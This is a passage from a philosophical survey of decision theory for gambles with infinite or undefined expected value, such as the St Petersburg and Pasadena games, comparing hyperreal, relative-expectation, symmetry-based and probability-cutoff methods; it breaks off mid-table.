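which approaches (ln k)/π as M grows. This gives the familiar 0.22 for k = 2, and −0.22 for k = 1/2. Cutting the gains about 23 times as far out as the losses gives a value of 1. Since k can be any positive number, the limit can be any real number.

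The Pasadena game is less sensitive to unequal cutoffs. Once M exceeds the first few payoffs, doubling the upper cutoff admits at most one extra gain. A gain on toss n adds only 1/n to the total, so the limit is still ln 2. Cutting the gains at M² instead raises the limit to 1.5 ln 2. Payoffs roughly double with each toss, so squaring the cutoff admits gains from about twice as many tosses, and in the limit there are two positive terms for each negative one.

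| Losses cut at −M, gains cut at | Pasadena, M = 52,428.8 | Pasadena, limit | Agnesi, M = 52,428.8 | Agnesi, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 2M | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| M² | 0.96 | 1.04 | 3.46 | ∞ |

The thin-tail condition explains the difference in the middle row. Gains between M and kM contribute at most kM · P(|X| > M), which goes to zero for any fixed k if the tail is thin. A finite weak expected value therefore stays the same as long as the two cutoffs grow in fixed proportion. A finite standard expected value stays the same for any pair of cutoffs that both grow without limit, because the gains and losses left out each shrink to zero in total. But if a gamble's gains and losses both have infinite totals, some pair of cutoffs will always change the result, because moving the upper cutoff far enough ahead of the lower one can add any amount.

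Lauwers and Vallentyne found that the Pasadena game's value is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs if windows can exclude outcomes by probability as well as size. They split each gain into several gains that differ from it by less than 0.1, each as improbable as a much later loss. Equal cutoffs on payoffs alone still give ln 2, but if the window widens so that more probable outcomes enter first, the losses are added early and the result is half of ln 2.

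### The case for equal cutoffs

Even without a natural zero, we can say that one payoff is as far above a reference point as another is below it. For a gamble that passes the addition test, the choice of reference point makes no difference. Equal cutoffs are therefore meaningful, but so is cutting gains twice as far out as losses, so this doesn't yet give a reason to prefer equal cutoffs.

Bets between two people provide a reason to cut both tails at the same distance. Suppose two people bet on Agnesi, with one receiving whatever the other loses, and both cut gains twice as far out as losses. The game is symmetrical, so each values her own side at 0.22. Both would pay a bookmaker 0.20 to arrange the bet, although their payoffs always cancel out. Cutting Pasadena at −M and M² causes a similar problem. The buyer values the game at 1.04, while the seller values her side at −0.35. At a price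 of 0.70, both expect to gain about a third of a unit, although their payoffs again cancel out. Equal cutoffs avoid this because the values they give the two sides of a bet always sum to zero.

This argument assumes that Agnesi has a value that depends only on the chances of its payoffs. If it does, that value should be 0, because reversing the sign of every payoff leaves the chances unchanged. Vallentyne and Lauwers reject the assumption for gambles of this kind. They hold that the symmetric St Petersburg game and its mirror image are incomparable rather than equally good, even though each gives the same chance of every payoff.

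Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011) defended symmetric windows more directly. They regarded expansions that go further in one direction as gimmicks, and described this as a normative claim about how to assess options, because the mathematics alone does not settle it. That seems right, and it leaves Pasadena in a better position than Agnesi. Both pass the addition test under equal cutoffs, but Agnesi's value of 0 depends on symmetry alone, while Pasadena's value is also supported by long-run averages and holds for any fixed ratio between the cutoffs.

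### Infinite values of different sizes

The St Petersburg game, a 50% chance of playing it, and a version with doubled prizes all have infinite principal values, so the method cannot rank them. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) also adds contributions in order of payoff, but records the running totals in a number system that distinguishes between infinite values.

The system is the hyperreal numbers, each represented by an infinite list of ordinary numbers. The list 5, 5, 5, … represents 5. The list 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents 1/ω, which is an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Lists are added and multiplied entry by entry.

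Two lists represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions counts as large. For every other set, one must decide whether it or its complement is large, and a consistent way of making all these decisions is called an ultrafilter. There are many ultrafilters, and no finite description can pick one out.

Ord defines an infinite sum as the number represented by its list of running totals. On this definition, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. Ord finds the expected value of the St Petersburg game by going through the possible levels of utility one by one, including those the game never pays.

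| Utility level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility × probability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

At level n the running total is log₂ n, rounded down, so the game's value is log₂ ω, rounded down. This value is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. A half chance of the game is worth exactly half as much as the game, as one would expect.

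Some values depend on the ultrafilter. The alternating St Petersburg game, for example, is worth −1 on some ultrafilters and 0 on others. Ord treats a claim as determinately true only if it holds on all of them, so it is determinate that the game is worth either −1 or 0, but not determinate which. Ord notes that if one doesn't commit to a particular ultrafilter, the method ranks options exactly as an overtaking rule does. For gambles, such a rule prefers the option whose truncated expectation eventually stays ahead. Unlike the overtaking rule, the method also assigns hyperreal values that can be used in further calculations.

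These numbers still depend on the order in which the terms are added. Ord points out that grouping the St Petersburg terms by coin toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω, which is infinitely larger than log₂ ω. For Agnesi the method gives 0, but only because the integral runs from −ω to ω. With an upper limit of 2ω the answer would be about 0.22, as before. Ord acknowledges that there is currently no principled reason for choosing ω as the limit, so the hyperreals can't settle the dispute over orders and cutoffs.

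Shifting the payoffs causes trouble here too, as Ord concedes. Adding 1 to every St Petersburg prize makes the game pay 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. At level 8 the original game has a running total of 3 and the improved game only 2.75, because the prize of 9 is not yet included. At level 9 the improved game is ahead, with 3.875 against 3. The same reversal occurs at every power of 2. If the powers of 2 form a large set under the ultrafilter, the improved game is worth infinitesimally less than the original. On other ultrafilters it is worth about 1 more. The method therefore doesn't determine whether raising every prize improves the game. Ord suggests arranging the states from worst to best and adding along the scale of probability instead of utility, which may avoid the problem, but he has not yet developed this into a full theory.

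Ord's method also violates continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be nothing, B a sure payoff of 1, and C the St Petersburg game. Any positive real probability of C makes the mixture infinitely valuable, and a probability of zero makes it worth nothing, so no real probability makes it exactly as good as B. Continuity also fails if B is the St Petersburg game and C is an outcome worth ω, because any positive real chance of that outcome is better than the game. Ord would either give up continuity or allow infinitesimal probabilities in the mixtures, and considers both reasonable when some options are worth infinitely more than others.

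Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, take the latter course with a different number system, John Conway's surreal numbers. They consider three coin tosses that all give an infinitely good outcome on heads, but give 10,000, nothing or −10,000 on tails. Standard expected value is infinite for all three. If the good outcome is worth ω, their surreal expected values are ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000, which rank them correctly. Chen and Rubio prove that surreal expected utility can represent preferences that are complete and transitive and satisfy versions of independence and continuity that allow surreal probabilities. But they limit the theory to finitely many states, so it can handle a single infinite prize but not the St Petersburg game, whose infinite expected value comes from adding infinitely many finite terms.

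## Comparing options by differences and by symmetry

It is often possible to tell which of two gambles is better without knowing what either is worth alone. For example, the Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, so it seems better whatever the Pasadena game is worth. One family of methods builds on this by evaluating the difference between two options. A more recent approach starts from symmetries in the payoffs and reaches many of the same comparisons.

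### Relative expectation

Mark Colyvan proposed relative expectation theory in 2008. To compare options A and B, one subtracts B's payoff from A's in every state, weights each difference by the probability of the state, and adds the results:

relative expectation of A over B = sum over all states s of P(s) × [A(s) − B(s)].

If this sum does not depend on the order in which its terms are added, A is at least as good as B exactly when the sum is zero or more. When both options have finite expected values, the relative expectation is the difference between those values, so the rule ranks them as expected value does.

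Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game in every state. Both games have infinite expectations, but Petrograd's relative expectation, the expected difference between its payoff and St Petersburg's, is 1. Vallentyne and Lauwers consider a game that pays 0.2 less than St Petersburg if the first toss lands heads and 1 more otherwise, so neither game is better in every state.

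| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2ⁿ |
| St Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2ⁿ |
| Modified game | 1.8 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 2ⁿ + 1 |
| Difference | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability × difference | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 1/2ⁿ |

The first state contributes −0.1 and the others contribute 0.5 in total, so the relative expectation is 0.4. Stochastic dominance cannot rank these games, because the modified game is less likely to pay more than 1.9 but more likely to pay more than 4.

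One infinitely valuable game can be 0.4 better than another because, as Vallentyne and Lauwers explain, "infinitely valuable" means only "better than anything of finite value". The modified game is as good as a St Petersburg game with 0.4 added to every prize, so it is worth paying up to 0.4 to swap the ordinary St Petersburg game for the modified one.

Relative expectation also settles the earlier choice between 1,000 and nothing, where each option has a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced by the same Pasadena game. The Pasadena payoffs cancel, so the option with 1,000 is better by 999.999. But the theory cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure payoff, because subtracting a constant leaves a gamble whose expected gains and expected losses are both still infinite.

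### The weak value of a difference

Vallentyne and Lauwers fill this gap by taking the weak expected value of the difference between two options' payoffs. In one of their examples, a single series of tosses determines both a St Petersburg prize and a Pasadena payoff. One option pays the St Petersburg prize alone, and the other pays the sum of the two (4, 2, 32/3, 12 and so on). The difference is the Pasadena game, which has a weak expected value of ln 2, so the second option is better by ln 2.

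This rule includes the earlier proposal about single gambles, since comparing Pasadena with an option that always pays nothing gives ln 2 again. It also extends to intervals, so if the difference between two options has the interval value [0, 1], the first is between 0 and 1 units better than the second.

Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively add that no other comparisons are sound, so a claim that one option is at least k units better must be supported by the long-run average of the difference. They therefore reject some natural judgements that two options are equally good. Suppose one option doubles the St Petersburg prize if an extra coin lands heads and pays nothing if it lands tails, while another does the reverse. The two give the same chance of every payoff, but Vallentyne and Lauwers call them incomparable because the average difference between them does not stay within any bounds in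 the long run.

### Why both options need the same states

Subtracting payoffs state by state makes sense only if each state fixes what both options would pay. When one gamble depends on a coin and another on a die, the states must be combinations such as "heads and an even number". One can always construct such combinations, but the comparison may depend on how the gambles are linked.

Meacham illustrates this with an Altadena game played on one coin and a Pasadena game played on another. Every Altadena payoff can now occur alongside every Pasadena payoff, and the positive and negative differences both have infinite totals. The relative expectation is therefore undefined, although it was 1 when the games shared a coin. Meacham finds this implausible, since using a different coin should not affect which game is better.

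The weak value of the difference is still 1 in this case, because each game's average converges in probability and so does the gap between the averages. But when Petrograd and St Petersburg are played on separate coins, the difference has no weak value, because their averages keep growing and the gap between them keeps fluctuating by amounts that do not shrink.

Colyvan's formula also assumes that the choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Meacham describes a friend who tosses a fair coin if you bet 1 unit on tails, but a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails if you bet 2 units. The small bet has a standard expected value of 0 and the large one has 2/3. Relative expectation cannot compare the bets, because the formula needs a single probability for tails and here that probability depends on the bet.

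### Three gambles with the same chances

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane raise the most serious difficulty for these methods in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They use a St Petersburg game, Z, and an extra fair coin to construct two more gambles, X₁ and X₂. In the table, n is the number of the toss on which the coin in Z first lands heads.

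| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X₁ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| X₂ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |
| X₁ − Z | 2ⁿ | 2 − 2ⁿ |
| X₂ − Z | 2 − 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| (X₁ − Z) + (X₂ − Z) | 2 | 2 |

X₁, X₂ and Z each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The differences X₁ − Z and X₂ − Z add up to a sure payoff of 2, so swapping Z for X₁ and swapping Z for X₂ cannot both be worth nothing, even though the identical probabilities seem to make all three gambles equally good.

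Seidenfeld and colleagues use Bruno de Finetti's theory, in which a person's prices are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. For a gamble with a finite expectation, coherence and equal treatment are compatible. Suppose X pays n, the number of tosses. W₁ pays n + 1 if the extra coin lands heads and 1 if tails, and W₂ pays 1 if heads and n + 1 if tails. These gambles also share one distribution, and W₁ + W₂ − X is always 2. If each has price v, then 2v − v = 2, so v is 2, the standard expected value. The St Petersburg version of this equation is 2v − 2v = 2, which no number satisfies.

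Relative expectation does not rank any of the three St Petersburg gambles above another. The gains and losses in X₁ − Z both have infinite totals, so the difference has no defined expectation, and Vallentyne and Lauwers treat the pair as incomparable. If large differences are cut off at the same size for gains and losses, the truncated expectation of X₁ − Z keeps moving between values near 1/2 and values near 1 as the cutoff rises. A rule that preferred whichever option eventually stayed ahead would therefore rank X₁ above Z, and X₂ above Z as well, although all three gambles give the same probabilities of the same payoffs.

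Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that coherent preferences over gambles with unbounded payoffs cannot depend on probability and utility alone. The alternative is to judge gambles only by the probabilities of their payoffs, and to deny that the difference in payoff between two equally good gambles must have zero value.

### Lining up payoffs from worst to best

Meacham takes the second approach. He argues that if someone cares only about money, her choice should depend only on how likely each option is to leave her with each amount. Two gambles with the same chances of each amount must therefore rank equally, even if different coins determine their payoffs.

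His Difference Minimizing Theory stops matching payoffs by state. It arranges each option's payoffs from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, giving each payoff a width equal to its probability. If A(x) and B(x) are the payoffs at point x, the comparison is

the integral from 0 to 1 of [A(x) − B(x)] dx.

Matching low payoffs with low ones and high with high makes the total size of the differences as small as possible, so fewer comparisons involve both infinite gains and infinite losses. When Altadena and Pasadena are played on separate coins, their matched payoffs now always differ by one unit, so the result is 1. X₁, X₂ and Z have identical arrangements, so every comparison among them gives 0. In the example of the friend with the biased coin, the large bet is 1 unit worse over the first third of the line, 3 units better over the next sixth and 1 unit better over the last half, so the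 result is 2/3.

Some differences still have infinite positive and negative totals after this rearrangement. Meacham uses their principal value, as long as it is stable when all the payoffs are shifted. If the truncated difference never converges but eventually stays above zero, he counts the first option as better, provided the difference passes the same stability test.

On this theory, committing in advance to a fair bet can make a game worse, an unwelcome consequence that Meacham accepts. Suppose a St Petersburg player may stake her winnings on one more toss, for double or nothing. The bet is fair because its expected value equals the prize she stakes, whatever that prize is. But if she commits to it before playing, she has a half chance of 0, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. The plain game offers the same chances, except that it pays 2 where this one pays 0, so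 it is better by 1 unit.

The reverse of the double-or-nothing game doubles the prize on tails instead of heads. Averaging the two games' payoffs in each state gives back the original St Petersburg game, which, oddly, is 1 unit better than either of them.

Meacham replies that the principles behind these objections hold for finitely many changes but fail for infinitely many. In a supporting example he credits to Easwaran, an unending series of fair double-or-nothing bets can turn a sure payoff of 1 into a sure payoff of 0, so nobody should expect infinitely many such replacements to preserve value.

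He also rejects the assumption by Seidenfeld and colleagues that if someone has no preference between a and b, and none between b and c, she has none between a and c. Meacham distinguishes having no preference between two options from regarding them as equally good. A person may have no preference between X₁ − Z and receiving nothing because she cannot compare them. She may be equally unable to compare receiving nothing with a slightly worsened version of X₁ − Z. She may still prefer X₁ − Z to the worsened version.

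This reply is plausible, but it depends on leaving some options unranked against each other, such as the symmetric St Petersburg game and a sure payoff of nothing. The game's gains and losses remain infinite however one arranges them, and its principal value fails the test of shifting the payoffs. Under Meacham's theory, either choice is permissible.

### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, also used a theory of relative utilities to compare gambles that have no value of their own. He first showed that even some games that closely resemble Pasadena have no weak expectation. His Arroyo game pays 2 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 1/12, and in general a gain or loss of size n + 1 with probability 1/(n² + n). The weighted payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, as in Pasadena. But the chance of a gain or loss larger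 than n + 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the product in the thin-tail condition is always 1 at these points, and Arroyo has no weak expectation.

Meacham objects that Bartha's theory yields no recommendation without further assumptions about the agent's preferences, which don't follow from the payoffs and probabilities. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek (2016) assessed relative expectations and relative utilities and judged that each helps but neither solves all the problems.

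### Rankings that survive shifting, stretching and negation

Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, reaches comparisons without averaging plays or choosing an order of adding. He proposes two principles for ranking gambles:

- Adding the same amount to every payoff of two gambles, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Negating every payoff reverses the ranking.

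The first principle resembles the point that utility has no natural zero or unit, but it goes further. Changing the scale assigns new numbers to the same outcomes, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does for temperatures. Goodsell's principle is about replacing the outcomes with others that stand in the same proportions. For example, suppose cake is at zero on the scale and a gamble is better than a sure cake. Then a gamble with every outcome twice as far from cake should also be better than a sure cake.

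Goodsell adds these principles to a fairly standard set of axioms, under which every pair of gambles has a ranking and the rankings are transitive. Independence and stochastic dominance hold, and gambles with finitely many outcomes are ranked by expected utility. Every real number is the utility of some outcome. He also treats gambles with the same probability distribution as the same gamble, so X₁, X₂ and Z count as one.

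Negating every payoff leaves an even chance of a gamble X or its negation −X unchanged, so the principles imply that this mixture must be worth 0. An even chance of X + c or −X is symmetrical around c/2, so it must be worth c/2. Since X has half the weight in the mixture, raising its payoffs by c makes it exactly c better, even if X has no expectation. Altadena is Pasadena with every payoff raised by 1, so it is 1 better.

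The alternating St Petersburg game, which pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, shows the principles at work on a game with no weak value and no principal value. Half the time it pays −2. The rest of the time, the remaining payoffs are the original ones multiplied by −2. If the game has a value V, then

V = ½(−2) + ½(−2V) = −1 + ½(−2V) = −1 − V,

so V = −1/2. Neither −1 nor 0, the two candidates in Ord's hyperreal method, satisfies this equation.

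Goodsell's proof does not need the equation's assumption that the game has a value. Suppose the game is better than a sure −1/2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so the game with its payoffs multiplied by −2 is worse than a sure 1. An even chance of that game or −2 is then worse than an even chance of 1 or −2, which is worth −1/2. But this mixture is the original game, which we supposed to be better than −1/2. Supposing that the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. By the axiom that any two options can be ranked, the game must therefore be exactly as good as −1/2. Without that axiom, the argument would show only that the game is neither better nor worse than −1/2, and someone who accepts incomparable options could agree with that but deny that the two are equally good.

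For the ordinary St Petersburg game, the corresponding equation is V = 1 + ½(2V) = 1 + V. It has no finite solution, as expected for a game that is better than every finite payoff.

### Why Pasadena comes out at ln 2

Goodsell needs a continuity axiom to value Pasadena. Suppose a series of gambles approaches a limit, meaning that their payoffs can be matched with the limit's so that the expected size of the difference goes to zero. Under the axiom, if every gamble in the series is at least as good as a given option, so is the limit. Goodsell proves that, given his other axioms, this axiom is equivalent to Colyvan's relative expectation theory. The symmetry principles alone yield the theory for differences with finitely many possible values, such as the 0.4 above.

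The proof for Pasadena compares it with a game that has larger losses, which Goodsell calls Highland Park.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 | −32/3 |
| Highland Park | 2 | −4 | 8/3 | −16/3 | 32/5 | −64/5 |

The larger losses make Highland Park worse than Pasadena by 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + …, which sums to ln 2 in any order because the terms all have the same sign. It remains to show that Highland Park is worth 0.

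Each loss in Highland Park is twice the gain before it and half as likely. Let Q be the gamble that pays only the gains, with their chances scaled up to total 1. Highland Park is then a 2/3 chance of Q and a 1/3 chance of Q multiplied by −2. Goodsell shows by relative expectation that Q is exactly as good as a quarter chance of Q with its payoffs quadrupled, and otherwise nothing. Q must also be exactly as good as a half chance of Q doubled. If halving the chance and doubling the payoffs made Q better or worse, doing it again would change it in the same direction, but doing it twice gives the quadrupled version, which is exactly as good as Q. Highland Park therefore keeps its value if a 1/3 chance of Q doubled replaces the 2/3 chance of Q. The result is a 1/3 chance of Q doubled, a 1/3 chance of Q multiplied by −2 and a 1/3 chance of nothing, which is symmetrical and worth 0.

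Fine showed that the standard axioms allow any finite value for the Pasadena game, a result Hájek and Nover discuss. Goodsell's additions to the axioms leave only ln 2, which is also the value that long-run averages give. He reports that Hájek had already counted five other proposals that agree with weak expectations on this value. The agreement is some evidence for ln 2, but less than six independent arguments would provide, because several of the proposals have a common origin.

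Arroyo also has a value of ln 2. Adding half a unit to every payoff gives pairs of gains and losses of equal size, 2.5 with −2.5, 4.5 with −4.5 and so on. Each gain is more likely than its matching loss, and the pairs' net contributions to the expected value add up to a finite total of ½ + ln 2. Subtracting the half unit leaves ln 2.

The gambles of Seidenfeld and colleagues are a useful test of the theory. X₁ − Z is an even chance of a St Petersburg prize or of 2 minus such a prize, which is symmetrical around 1. Goodsell's principles therefore value it at 1. They also value X₂ − Z at 1, and the two values add up to the sure 2. Yet X₁ and Z are equally good, because they have the same distribution. On these axioms, the value of a difference can therefore differ from the difference in value. Relative expectation avoids this conflict because it applies only when the difference has a standard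 expected value. The drawback that Meacham accepts also arises here, since stochastic dominance still ranks the plain St Petersburg game above the double-or-nothing version.

### What the consistency proof establishes

Goodsell proves that these principles, though strong, are consistent with each other. He starts from a partial ranking in his earlier work. It ranks one gamble at least as high as another if, for any given margin, its truncated expectation falls short of the other's by no more than that margin once the truncation limits are large enough. This ranking satisfies every principle except the requirement that every pair of gambles be ranked. Whenever two gambles are unranked, one can add a ranking between them, along with whatever follows by mixing, rescaling and negating, without creating a contradiction. Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory equivalent to the axiom of choice,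 then guarantees that a complete ranking exists.

The proof does not construct that ranking, and different choices in the proof may lead to different rankings. Goodsell notes a result by Lauwers that, given the other axioms, completeness is unacceptable to mathematicians who require explicit constructions. Consistency does not show that the axioms are true. Vallentyne and Lauwers would reject two of the axioms, because they allow incomparable gambles and hold that gambles with the same distribution are not always equally good.

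### What becomes comparable

The methods agree where relative expectation applies, but they start to differ as the tails get heavier. Each number in the table is how much better the first option is than the second, and a dash means the method does not compare them.

| Comparison | Colyvan | Vallentyne and Lauwers | Meacham | Goodsell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified game over St Petersburg, same coin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
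| Altadena over Pasadena, separate coins | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Petrograd over St Petersburg, separate coins | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Pasadena over nothing | – | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Arroyo over nothing | – | – | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Symmetric St Petersburg over nothing | – | – | – | 0 |
| Alternating St Petersburg over nothing | – | – | – | −1/2 |

Applying weak expected value to each gamble separately would settle only the comparisons in the second and fourth rows. Taking differences also lets us compare games of infinite value with each other, and symmetry lets us compare games whose averages never converge. The added comparisons in the last two rows depend on the assumption that every pair of gambles can be ranked.

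Even Goodsell's axioms may not settle every comparison. He conjectures that they imply either the weak-expectation rule or the stronger principal-value rule, but does not prove it. The gamble to which Vallentyne and Lauwers give the interval [0, 1] is a harder case. Neither their theory nor Meacham's ranks it against a sure payoff of 0.5. Goodsell's axioms require that the two be ranked, but none of his theorems determines how.

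## Ignoring outcomes of very small probability

Standard expected value gives the St Petersburg game that stops after toss 100 a value of 100, and none of the methods described so far lowers it. Anyone who finds this unreasonably high has to depart from expected value even where it is well defined. The oldest way to do so is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below a set cutoff, however good or bad the outcome is.

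Nicolaus Bernoulli himself suggested that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation (quoted in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, 2022). He thought the idea deserved examination, but others proposed the numerical thresholds.

### Reasons for a cutoff

| Proposer | Cutoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | About the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, which a man who believes himself healthy ignores |
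| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which keeps nobody awake |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row with a fair coin |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Buffon infers what people ought to ignore from what they do ignore. He would need the further premise that everyday reactions to risk are rational. Bradley Monton avoids this problem by making the cutoff subjective, within reason, so that no single number is right for everyone. Kosonen finds that acceptable for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is better.

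Monton's main argument in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) is that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. One such situation is Pascal's Mugging, Nick Bostrom's story in which a stranger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises a vast reward by magic. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) gives a version in which the stranger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days and Pascal puts the chance that the stranger is honest at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The offer's expected value is therefore 100 happy days, while Pascal values the wallet at only one. If Pascal lowers the probability, the stranger can raise the reward.

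Pruss (2023) points out that such cases do not depend on infinity. If the full St Petersburg game is worth a decade of torture, so is some version that stops after a fixed number of tosses, and accepting the torture for the shorter game seems even stranger. He takes this to support Monton's view.

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Nicholas Smith (2014) defends a weaker claim. He argues that for any lottery in any decision there is some positive probability ε such that a rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than ε. Decision theory already requires agents to ignore outcomes of probability zero. Smith holds that no practical norm can require infinite precision, so this requirement must allow some tolerance around zero. The size of ε can vary from one lottery to another.

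Smith's argument shows only that agents may ignore outcomes of very small probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent who counts every St Petersburg prize and pays a fortune for a ticket doesn't break any of Smith's rules. Monton goes further, holding that agents should treat very small probabilities as zero.

### St Petersburg with a cutoff of one in a million

The simplest version, the single-outcome rule, deletes every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff. It then divides the other probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1, and takes the expected value of the remaining outcomes.

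A cutoff of one in a million includes the St Petersburg prize for toss 19, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288, but excludes the prize for toss 20, which has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. The nineteen remaining terms contribute one unit each, and dividing by the total probability of those outcomes raises the sum only to 19.00004. Halving the cutoff includes one more toss and adds about one unit. The game is therefore worth about 13 with Buffon's cutoff, 17 with Condorcet's and 50 with Monton's.

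Other versions use an outcome's place in the whole distribution instead of its own probability. The tail rule orders the payoffs from worst to best and removes a probability equal to the cutoff from each end. The capping rule keeps the improbable prizes but counts each as the largest prize the player has a non-negligible chance of equalling or beating. It treats losses the same way.

| Version | Treatment of the St Petersburg prizes | Value |
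|---|---|---|
| Single-outcome rule | Removes every prize above 524,288 | 19.00 |
| Tail rule | Removes every prize above 1,048,576, a little of the chance of that prize, and a millionth from the chance of winning 2 | 19.95 |
| Capping rule | Counts every prize above 1,048,576 as 1,048,576 | 21.00 |

A cutoff also gives the Pasadena game a value, because only finitely many terms remain. Under the single-outcome rule, these terms add up to 0.72. Lowering the cutoff to one in two million includes the next loss, which reduces the value to 0.67.

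Unlike a rule that ignores outcomes below a probability cutoff, weak expected value never discards an outcome from a single play. The size cutoff in Feller's test rises without bound, so every payoff eventually counts in full, whereas a probability cutoff stays fixed. A ticket with a 1-in-2-million chance of a billion has a weak expected value of 500, but its value is zero under a rule that ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million. Some critics argue that weak expected value also neglects small probabilities, because it requires only that the average very probably be close to its limit.

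However, a finite value can still be very large. If the prizes are 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the game is worth more than a million under the single-outcome rule, although the player has a 99 percent chance of winning no more than 16,384. Kosonen makes a related objection about chances just above the cutoff. If the cutoff is slightly below 1 in 2 quadrillion and utility has no ceiling, any sure finite payoff is worse than a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of some good enough outcome. Preferring that chance seems no less fanatical than preferring a slightly smaller one. A vague cutoff might reduce this problem but would not remove it.

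### Finer descriptions

The single-outcome rule requires a way of counting outcomes. A shuffled deck can have about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so each order is far less likely than any proposed cutoff, yet one is certain to occur. An agent who counted each order as a separate outcome would ignore all of them and have nothing left to evaluate.

Kosonen considers a natural repair, which is to treat outcomes as the same unless the agent prefers one to the other. Most card orders then count as one outcome, because nobody cares which one comes up. But outcomes that differ even slightly in value still count separately. Suppose each St Petersburg prize comes with a random bonus of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, all equally likely. Each outcome now has a thousandth of its old probability, so at a cutoff of one in a million only the first nine tosses count. The bonus adds about half a unit to each prize on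 average, but the game's value falls from 19 to about 9.5. With a million possible bonuses, every outcome falls below the cutoff.

Lowering the cutoff whenever this happens doesn't help if every outcome has probability zero, as when a perfectly sharp dart lands on a board where each point has a different value. The tail rule does better because it uses the total probability of all outcomes at least as good as a given one. Splitting a prize into a thousand slightly different prizes barely changes that total, so the bonus raises the game's value by about half a unit, as it should.

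### Dominated options

If the cutoff is one in a million, the single-outcome rule gives a 1-in-2-million chance of winning a million the same value as nothing, even though the chance can't turn out worse than nothing and might turn out better. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes the same insensitivity to harms. Agents who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk.

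Using the ignored outcomes as tiebreakers would fix this case. If two options have equal value without those outcomes, the rule compares their ordinary expected values, so having the ticket is better than having nothing. Kosonen shows that tiebreakers are not enough, with an example that uses a cutoff of 3 percent to keep the numbers simple.

| Probability of state | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% | Value after the cutoff |
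|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 5.05 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5.00 |

B is at least as good as A in every state and better in one, but the rule strictly prefers A, so adding a tie-breaker would not help. The rule ignores the chance of 100, which is 1 percent for A and 2 percent for B. That leaves A with a 50 percent chance of 10 and B with only a 49 percent chance, because B gives 100 in one state where A gives 10.

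The tail rule and the capping rule both give A and B the same value, about 5.1, because moving a payoff from 10 to 100 changes only the part of the distribution that the cutoff affects. The tiebreaker then correctly selects B.

### Small differences between options

The tail rule has a weakness in Pascal's Mugging because it ignores the mugger's promised reward only if the agent is very unlikely to get anything as good. If she already gives heaven a non-negligible chance, outcomes that good are not in the ignored tail, so under the rule she should pay the mugger.

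She may reply that heaven is irrelevant, because handing over the wallet has only a tiny chance of making a difference. One way to apply this idea is to compare two options state by state. The agent groups together states that have the same pair of payoffs, and ignores any group whose probability is below the cutoff. Kosonen shows that this rule can produce a cycle. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the cutoff is 2 percent.

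| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
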